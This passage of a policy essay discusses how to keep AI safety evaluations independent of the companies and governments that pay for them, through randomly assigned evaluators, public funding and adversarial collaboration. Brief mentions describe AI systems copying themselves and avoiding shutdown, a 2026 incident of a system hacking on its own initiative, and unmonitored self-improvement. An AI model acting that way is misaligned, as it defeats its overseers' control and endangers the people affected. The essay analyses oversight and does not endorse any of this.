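**There are few qualified evaluators.** OpenAI's four embedded assessors make up a good part of the field. If a clearinghouse needed one of them to assess Anthropic, it would probably have to exclude Goodfire, and perhaps Transluce, because of their financial ties to Anthropic or its employees. Excluding both would leave it choosing at random between Apollo Research and METR, which study different problems. In Gujarat, by contrast, any certified auditor could take the same samples. Steady fees could attract new evaluators, which is one of the proposal's aims, but training them would take time.

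Until then, the length of an assignment probably matters more than whether it is random. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an evaluator of a frontier AI company certainly would. The clearinghouse could assign an evaluator to a company for three years, forbid either to end the arrangement early except for misconduct, and then require a break of several years. The evaluator would have little reason to please the company to get invited back. It might still hope for work from the company's rivals, but they would not choose their evaluators either.

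**Secret information.** Even if the clearinghouse chooses the evaluator, the company could still control what the evaluator sees and publishes. In the Six Cities reanalysis, Krewski's team examined records that Harvard could not release, and other people could then rely on the team's report. A second evaluator could do the same with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. However, Harvard was protecting the people in its study and wanted to end the controversy. An AI company is also protecting its commercial position, and may not want a second group of outsiders to see its training methods. The company would have to agree to the second review before anyone knew the findings.

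Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies whose models could pose systemic risks already have to give outside evaluators free access to test them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Such access is useful but much narrower than access to the companies' internal records.

**The lack of an agreed measurement** may be the hardest difference to overcome. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same equipment, so a large gap between their readings was a reason for suspicion. If two evaluators disagree widely about how fast a company's models are improving, both may be honest, since METR's own analyses of Anthropic differed widely. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then mean paying them to agree with whoever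 checked their work.

Rechecks in AI would also be too few to reveal a modest bias. Suppose an evaluator's reports are too favourable by an average of d, and the difference between an honest report and its recheck has a standard deviation of s. To have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% level of significance, one needs about

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

pairs of reports and rechecks. The average understatement in Gujarat's old system was 0.30 standard deviations. With d = 0.3 and s = 1, n is about 87. Duflo and colleagues had 1,118 pairs, but a clearinghouse that rechecked ten AI assessments a year would need almost nine years, by which time the models and the tests would have changed completely.

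A clearinghouse could still recheck the parts of an assessment that have definite answers, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it described, used the right version of the model, and reported all the results. This would catch invented or missing data, which were the main problem in Gujarat. Standard tests with hidden questions would let it check more. The US standards agency, NIST, has started a programme of this kind, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme has few datasets so far and that NIST warned against drawing broad conclusions from the scores. For questions of judgement, a recheck would be less useful than having another team try other reasonable methods and publish how much the answer changed, as in the second stage of the Six Cities reanalysis.

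**Voluntary participation.** In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked being shut down and losing its water and electricity, yet about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted nothing in a typical year. Some had closed or were disputing whether the rules applied to them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the old system were among those that submitted no audit. An AI company that opts into a clearinghouse could presumably also opt out, and would have most reason to do so when it expected a bad report. Companies could then avoid unwelcome evaluators almost as easily as they can now.

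A binding term would remove much of that freedom. A company could join for five years, accept whichever evaluators the clearinghouse sent, and agree that the clearinghouse would disclose any refusal. Companies might accept this if membership brought some legal protection or became a condition of selling to the government. Otherwise a law or a court would have to require it, as the court did in Gujarat. How much the companies' critics could trust the clearinghouse would then depend partly on whether a president could control the agency that ran it.

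## Is government money more independent?

Government money protects AI safety researchers from some of the commercial pressure that comes with relying on a few donors and companies. Governments don't need AI companies' fees, and they are less likely than the field's main donors to own AI shares. But government money also makes researchers dependent on ministers or a president. Since 2025, American officials have repeatedly changed the leadership, aims and output of the country's main AI testing center.

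### The case for public funding

Governments could pay for far more AI safety research than they do. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has a budget of £9.22 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. One per cent of that would be more than three times the amount awarded in the first round of the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended.

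Public research funders usually ask outside scientists to judge proposals, so a researcher who doubted that AI was likely to cause a catastrophe would not have to persuade one of the few dozen people who make private AI safety grants. However, officials decide which subjects to invite proposals on, and reviewers can be as attached to a field's assumptions as donors are.

Legislators can demand explanations from a public body. In the summer of 2026, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, and Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, both wrote to the administration about reports that it had stopped the testing center from publishing some of its work. Good Ventures doesn't have to answer to anyone in this way. Freedom-of-information laws also help, but they generally exempt classified material and trade secrets, which cover much of what an AI tester learns.

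The argument that governments have no stake in a company's share price is getting weaker. In October 2026 Britain announced another £60 million for a state fund that invests directly in British AI companies, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In August the Congressional Research Service had briefed the US Congress on government investment in AI companies in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

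Even a government that owns no shares in its country's AI companies may want them to win. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race for "Super Intelligence" and adds, "We intend to win it." Ministers who have promised voters growth from AI have an electoral reason to dislike a report that recommends slowing down. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use AI models and may prefer to keep some of the models' weaknesses secret.

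### What governments pay for now

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, tests unreleased models and does its own research. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million.

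Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year government loan. It says the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. HM Treasury has since announced an additional £120 million for the British institute.

Public money doesn't yet have the advantage of scale. Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend more than 60 times CAISI's funding on AI safety in 2026. The gap may narrow a little. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, even though the same request would cut NIST's budget as a whole. The administration evidently wants CAISI to do more of some kinds of work.

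Both bodies mostly employ their own researchers. The Alignment Project instead funds outside researchers, who propose their own projects. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each on average. Canada has joined through its own AI safety institute. According to Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, the Canadian program funded projects by four researchers in Canada.

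The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also funds AI research through peer review. Its page on the subject, *Super Intelligence*, emphasises American leadership and competitiveness. In 2023 NSF partnered with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures on a programme for safe machine-learning systems, so a public scheme doesn't always bring new sponsors into the field. The European Union supports AI research mainly through Horizon Europe, its general research programme, in which outside experts score proposals. Spending on AI safety by either body is hard to estimate because the work is spread across broader programmes.

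NSF has some protection that a private foundation's grantees lack, because Congress sets its budget. The White House proposed large cuts for fiscal year 2026, but Congress largely preserved core research funding, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. The White House proposed cuts again for 2027. When Congress disagrees with the president, it can act as something like a second sponsor, as it did for JASON in 2019.

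### Companies that help pay

The UK government's *The Alignment Project* lists nine members of the project's funding coalition, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder was an early investor in Anthropic. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported at the launch that the support would include up to £5 million in cloud computing credits and venture capital from private funders.

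It is unclear how much influence these funders have over the awards. The project has expert advisers, but they may only recommend proposals and leave the final choice to the funders. The Canadian awards suggest that a funder may be able to choose which projects it supports. If Anthropic can do the same, it could not stop another funder from supporting a project, but it would tend to fund research it found useful.

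This may do little harm, since a company and the public both gain if researchers find better ways to control AI. Company and public interests diverge when a researcher wants to show that a method Anthropic relies on doesn't work. The project could deal with this by keeping companies out of the selection and publishing which funder paid for each award.

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will rely on companies more heavily. HM Treasury has promised it £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab's main job is to detect biological threats, not to judge the companies, so the conflict of interest is limited for now. It would become serious if ministers also asked the lab whether the companies' models make biological weapons easier to build.

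The AI Security Institute depends on companies for access, whatever its budget. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that developers respect the institute: "That is why it has early access". The institute therefore has the same problem as METR, because its access depends on developers' good opinion of it. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents about their recent models, both listed vulnerabilities the institute had found. But companies may welcome such findings, because they can fix the faults before release.

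A government, unlike a philanthropist, could change this by law. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to give it access to a general-purpose model for evaluation. This power may matter more for independence than any of the budgets above, because the company could not end the relationship after a bad report.

### What Britain changed in 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later he explained the new remit in a letter to a parliamentary committee (Kyle 2025). The institute would keep working on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the possibility that AI systems could become dangerous without human direction. It would gain a team on criminal misuse, working with the interior ministry, and take a leading role in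 testing models wherever they came from. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would handle through other programmes.

The last of these also survived in practice. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, confirms that the institute was still researching loss of control more than a year later. So people who took the word "security" to mean that Britain had given up on AI safety were mostly wrong.

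The letter is good evidence that a sponsor chose the institute's questions and that a minister could change them without a new law. There is no evidence that Kyle changed them to suppress a finding. He announced the change less than four weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and Britain had reason to please an administration that disliked talk of AI safety. But any American influence on the decision is inferred from the timing, and a government that cared mainly about weapons and crime might have made the same choice without American pressure.

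### What changed at the American center

CAISI began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it under its new name in June 2025. (This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes.)

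Aims changed more in the US than in Britain. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping to deploy American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. The center kept its testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but Gates and Szakal list that work alongside "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An agency that must promote American AI has a conflict of interest when it judges American AI, much as RAND did when it advised the Air Force from inside an aircraft company.

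According to NIST's list, all the assessments of particular models that the center has published since mid-2025 have covered Chinese models, although it has also described working with American developers. Under its old name, the center published the results of a test of an American model that it and the British institute had run together before the model's release.

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report). NIST's list includes later assessments of three Chinese models, one of them joint with the British institute, and some technical guidance, so ABC News went too far when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. But even the work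 on Chinese models seems to have narrowed. Khanna cited reports that the latest assessments left out propaganda and censorship, which CAISI was supposed to study under Trump's own AI Action Plan.

The new aims and the published output are on record, but the order to pause comes from unnamed officials, whose reasons can only be inferred. They may have wanted to spare American companies embarrassment, but security is also a plausible reason. According to Budd's letter, the June order created a classified process for measuring how well models can hack and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A public account of what a new model can break into might help attackers, but that concern would not explain the missing findings on Chinese censorship.

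The clearest case of political control involved the center's leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A government can therefore be biased against a company as well as towards it. If CAISI published a harsh report on Anthropic's Claude, readers would have to wonder whether the White House had wanted one.

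### Closer to the president and the prime minister

Both governments have since moved their AI testers closer to the centre of government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. ABC News later reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In July, a new British government abolished the technology department. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* assigns the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office.

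Being close to power can make findings harder to ignore. CAISI tested an Anthropic model days before the administration took the model offline in 2026, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The British institute seems to have more influence, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Some supporters of the American move hope it will bring CAISI more attention and money.

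The drawback is that the people who receive an unwelcome finding can also prevent others from seeing it. In Britain, the institute now shares an office with a taskforce whose aims include using AI to boost growth and public services, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. If the institute found that a model the taskforce had chosen for hospitals was unsafe, it would have to tell the office that had promoted the model. There is no sign of interference so far, but the arrangement is only a few months old.

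### Who could stop an unwelcome study?

Public money can reach researchers in several ways, and they differ a good deal in who can stop a study.

| Form of funding | Who could stop a study from starting | Who could stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed grant | Reviewers, or officials who leave the subject out | Usually nobody, but officials may be able to cancel the remaining money |
| Agency's own laboratory | The head of the agency, a minister or the president | The same people |
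| Contracted center | The agency that approves and pays for its work | Often the agency, as with the Army's study of Iraq planning |
| International fund | Its governing board; one government could refuse only its own share | Usually nobody, if grantees keep the right to publish |

A peer-reviewed grant to a university gives the most freedom to publish. The researcher may also have a salary that doesn't depend on the grant, as JASON's members do. But peer review protects a project only if officials follow the reviewers' advice. In 2025 NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants that reviewers had approved, many of them on diversity or misinformation. In an executive order that August, the president told political appointees to review new grants and said that peer reviewers' recommendations were only advisory. A president can now stop much unwelcome research before it starts, though he can't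 prevent professors from publishing what they have already found.

An agency's own laboratory offers the least protection from the government. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court rulings have made it harder for any federal agency to be independent. *Slaughter*, which arose from Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, weakened the protection from dismissal that Congress had given the heads of such agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

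*Slaughter* makes little difference to CAISI now, because an office inside the Commerce Department never had that protection. It matters more for proposals to make the center more secure. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer argues that this would help insulate the center from political influence. The law would make the center harder to abolish, but a president could probably still replace its director with someone more agreeable.

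Congress would do better to write rules about what CAISI must do. It could set a deadline for the center to publish unclassified assessments, and require it to tell Congress about any test that officials cancelled or delayed. A president could still put pressure on the staff, but hiding a finding would then mean breaking a specific law. *Loper Bright* is another reason to be specific. If Congress wants an agency to see unreleased models, it should state that companies must provide them, since a company could otherwise persuade a court that a vague law doesn't require this.

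A contracted center puts some distance between researchers and officials, but under the American rules it might be no freer than CAISI unless its contract gave it a right to publish.

An international fund would be the hardest for one government to control. The Alignment Project is a partial example. Canada's share came through a Canadian organisation, so a British minister could not have stopped those awards just by withdrawing British money. But the British institute leads the project, and the prime minister's office now controls the institute. A fund would be much safer if it had its own staff, was paid several years' money in advance and got no more than a quarter of its money from any one member. Its members would also have different interests, because most countries have no frontier AI company to protect.

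Such a fund could pay for research that the American or British government disliked, but it could not force a company to give researchers access to its models. Government laboratories get that access more easily, but their staff have the least freedom to publish what they find. The British institute could combine access with freedom to publish by letting researchers with outside grants examine its test results under security rules, and by settling their right to publish their conclusions beforehand.

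## Can adversarial collaboration correct for a shared sponsor or outlook?

A fund with several governments behind it could still support only researchers who start from the same assumptions. Adversarial collaboration addresses this more directly by having people who disagree run a study together, after they agree on the question, the method and which results would support each side. This can expose hidden assumptions and make it harder to read the results selectively. But someone still has to choose the topic, invite the opponents and pay them, and a sponsor who does all three can determine much of the outcome in advance.

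### Kahneman's method

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed the method as an alternative to the usual exchange of critiques and replies in journals. The best-known example is a dispute about an imaginary woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which must be wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

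Kahneman thought people made this error because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist bank teller. Ralph Hertwig blamed the wording, since "and" can also join two separate groups, as in an invitation to friends and colleagues. He proposed wording he thought was clearer, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted the error would remain.

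*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reported three experiments, with Mellers as the neutral arbiter. Students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and different students judged different descriptions.

| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | Hertwig's phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design, with one unrelated occupation also to judge | 24.6 | 40.2 |
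| Hertwig's follow-up, with nothing else to judge | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's follow-up, with five other descriptions to rank and judge | 14.3 | 22.8 |

Each man's follow-up experiment gave the result he had predicted, much as drug companies can get favorable results by choosing the rival treatment and the dose. If the two had worked separately, each might have published only the experiment that supported his view. They published together, so readers could see that the answer depended on what else the students had to judge.

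Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about what the results meant. A later replication somewhat favored Kahneman's view. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) found no support for Hertwig's explanation and found the error again for Linda, but not for a second imaginary person, James.

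Mellers and colleagues also set out a protocol. Before the first study, each side states which results would change its mind at least a little, and the arbiter records this so that nobody can misremember it. Each side may then propose one more experiment. The arbiter controls the data, limits how much each side may write if they still disagree, and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. They called the method new, but corrected this in an *Erratum* (2001) after Edwin Locke told them he had worked similarly with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

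### Which kinds of influence it can reach

Adversarial collaboration is best suited to correcting biased assumptions and one-sided interpretation. Robert Winkle and Joel Morganroth, the heart researchers whom drug companies treated differently, disagreed about how to test the same drugs. To run a trial together, they would have had to agree whether success meant fewer irregular heartbeats or fewer deaths. The arbiter's control of the data would also have made it difficult to leave a bad result unpublished.

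But no drug company had to pay for such a trial, and adversarial collaboration can't make a sponsor fund research on a question it would rather avoid. It also doesn't correct an assumption that both sides share. This matters in AI safety, where one funder supplies more than half of the philanthropic money.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. Most thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 said they would do it again.

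These figures are probably too favorable, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The arbiters' accounts are more useful for judging sponsor influence. The arbiters could see the choices each team would have made without its opponents, and thought those choices could have led to confident and contradictory results.

Participants most often advised choosing an adversary carefully and looking for someone open and respectful. This is sensible for two scientists who want to finish a paper, but it becomes a weakness if a sponsor chooses the adversary, because the sponsor can pass over its harshest critics as difficult to work with.

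Opponents can also agree on a test that doesn't matter much. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, describes how researchers have to find an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction, and may end up testing something peripheral to all of them. Similarly, a company and its critic might mainly disagree about whether the company would delay a profitable release, but agree to measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests because both can count refusals.

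### The sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the largest test of adversarial collaboration on AI risk. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

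The 11 sceptics had all taken part in the institute's forecasting tournament the year before and put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions, and two were experts in relevant fields. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%.

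Participants debated online and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, usually with a moderator. In the calls they had to summarise each other's views. The institute paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Five sceptics raised their estimates and six concerned participants lowered theirs, but the two groups stayed far apart. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of those six concerned participants attributed the change to policymakers' growing interest in AI, not to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

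The two groups were much closer about the longer term. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics mostly expected change to come later, with a median date of 2450 for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

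### Questions that might divide or reconcile them

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The table gives each group's median forecasts for five of these events and its estimates of the risk of catastrophe if each one occurred.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it occurs: concerned | Risk if it occurs: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
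| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters put the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

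The METR question did most to reduce disagreement, but the expected reduction was small. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%. They were therefore 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If it did not, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. The expected gap is

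q × 30.3 + (1 − q) × 19.2,

where q is the chance that METR finds the abilities. Averaging the odds that Blake and Yael gave makes q about 0.222, and the expected gap about 21.7 points. So the best question available would bring them only about one point closer, and only because Yael would worry less if nothing happened.

Each group would learn most from people like itself. The concerned participants would cut their estimate to 6% if the AI safety researchers became less worried, while the median sceptic's estimate would not change. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters changed their minds. This suggests that a funder who consults only one group will hear its members confirm each other's judgement, even if they are all sincere.

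The conditional forecasts are shaky, however, because participants spent about ten minutes on most of them. On one question, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk if AI caused two increasingly deadly disasters was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions run until 2030, so few can have a final answer yet. The mathematical one probably does, because its list includes the Riemann hypothesis, which was proved with AI in November 2026. The sceptics had thought such a result twice as likely as the concerned group had, so their forecast was better. But neither group expected such a result to change its view of the risk very much, and the concerned group thought it would be slightly reassuring.

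Participants also forecast whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. The median concerned participant gave this a 30% chance and the median sceptic 5%. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 partly matches this question, because hacking on the system's own initiative counted as seeking power, but the answer also depends on what the developer did to the system afterwards.

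In the earlier tournament, where the sceptics were recruited, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to test results that then occurred. You On AI is a secondary source, but the Olympiad forecasts are consistent with its account. Because both groups erred in the same direction, arguing with each other was unlikely to correct the error.

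### Who paid for the study

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded the study and played a considerable part in it. Its staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group and recommended background reading for the sceptics, including a series of essays by its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. One of its experts joined others from DeepMind and a British government research agency in answering the sceptics' questions. Panels of the funder's researchers were to decide the answers to several of the study's questions, including whether AI had been responsible for solving a mathematical problem.

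The sponsor's interests clearly affected the choice of topic, participants and reading, but there is little sign that they affected the findings. The institute reported that after weeks of discussion and reading from the sponsor's list, the median sceptic put the chance at about one in 800, a lower figure than a funder worried about AI would have hoped for. This is a modest pass on the second test.

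The institute also picked the sceptics mainly by their earlier forecasts, which gave the sponsor less room to choose weak opponents. But people who think that extinction from AI is the wrong question to study were unlikely to enter a tournament about existential risk. A better design would have let the sceptics assign reading to the concerned group and let a panel approved by both sides settle disputed questions.

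### A joint statement without a test

In April 2025 two groups published influential and very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, whose authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, described AI transforming the world within a decade once it could automate AI research. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that its effects would spread gradually, like those of earlier technologies. In their newsletter of the same name, they explained why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

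That November, members of both groups nevertheless published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* group conceded that in 2029 AI might still be failing at routine tasks and be too unreliable for work where mistakes are unacceptable. They also agreed that spreading useful AI through the economy would be good. Kapoor (2025) and Narayanan accepted that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, so safety can't rest on training alone, and that governments should prevent AI from improving itself without anyone monitoring it.

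Both sides supported independent audits, more openness from developers, and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. These concessions are useful to a government that has to act before anyone knows which forecast is right. They are weaker than the results of a proper adversarial collaboration, because the statement involved no experiment and no arbiter. The two sides mostly found policies that made sense under both forecasts, so neither had to give up its own.

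### Team B

The most notorious attempt to correct a shared outlook with outside critics took place in American intelligence. In the 1970s the CIA and other agencies produced regular National Intelligence Estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. A board that advised the president on intelligence found weaknesses in one estimate and proposed that outsiders examine the same secret evidence. According to Fandom's *Team B*, the CIA's top analysts opposed the idea, but the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, approved it in May 1976.

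Sixteen outside experts formed three teams, one each on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy, and strategy and objectives. The third became known as Team B. Its chairman was Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia who already took a grim view of Soviet intentions.

Personal connections helped fill the team. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a hostile account, quotes Pipes as saying that he chose Paul Wolfowitz "because Richard Perle recommended him so highly". Perle was an aide to Henry Jackson, a senator who opposed concessions to the Soviet Union. Wolfowitz and two other advisers to the team were close associates of Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's study of bomber bases.

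Team B concluded that the estimates had seriously understated the Soviet threat. Its defenders think it corrected a real bias. Pipes, in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, traced the path by which many Americans came to believe that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nuclear weapons therefore had no rational offensive use. Team B accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought the same way. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprinted parts of the report, praised the report for challenging the habit of assessing each Soviet weapon in isolation and argued that American intelligence still makes some of the same mistakes.

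The defenders have a point about the CIA, since people in an agency can share an outlook as easily as a group of grantees can. But Team B's own estimates fared badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. *Team B*, an encyclopedia article, reports that Anne Cahn, a former official of the US arms control agency, reviewed the team's specific claims about weapons and judged that "they were all wrong". It also quotes Bush's later conclusion that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy".

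The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the main fault in how the A-B Team exercise was set up. Its report, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, called outside review legitimate and accepted some of the criticisms, especially on technical questions. But the committee found that the advisory board and the CIA's director had arranged the exercise so that the team on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to judge whose estimates were correct, so its objection did not depend on Team B's later record.

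The Team B exercise was adversarial but involved little collaboration. The two sides wrote separate reports, and no arbiter made them say beforehand what evidence would change their minds. It would have been easier to agree on such evidence for missile accuracy than for Soviet leaders' intentions, which may be one reason the technical criticisms held up better.

An AI company that picks its own critics could choose mild ones, the reverse of what happened in 1976, even if it lets several evaluators disagree in public. A philanthropic funder could do the same unintentionally by inviting only the sceptics its staff already know and like. It would be safer if the sponsor paid the whole cost in advance to an arbiter both sides accept and the critics nominated their own representatives, though the sponsor could still choose the topic.
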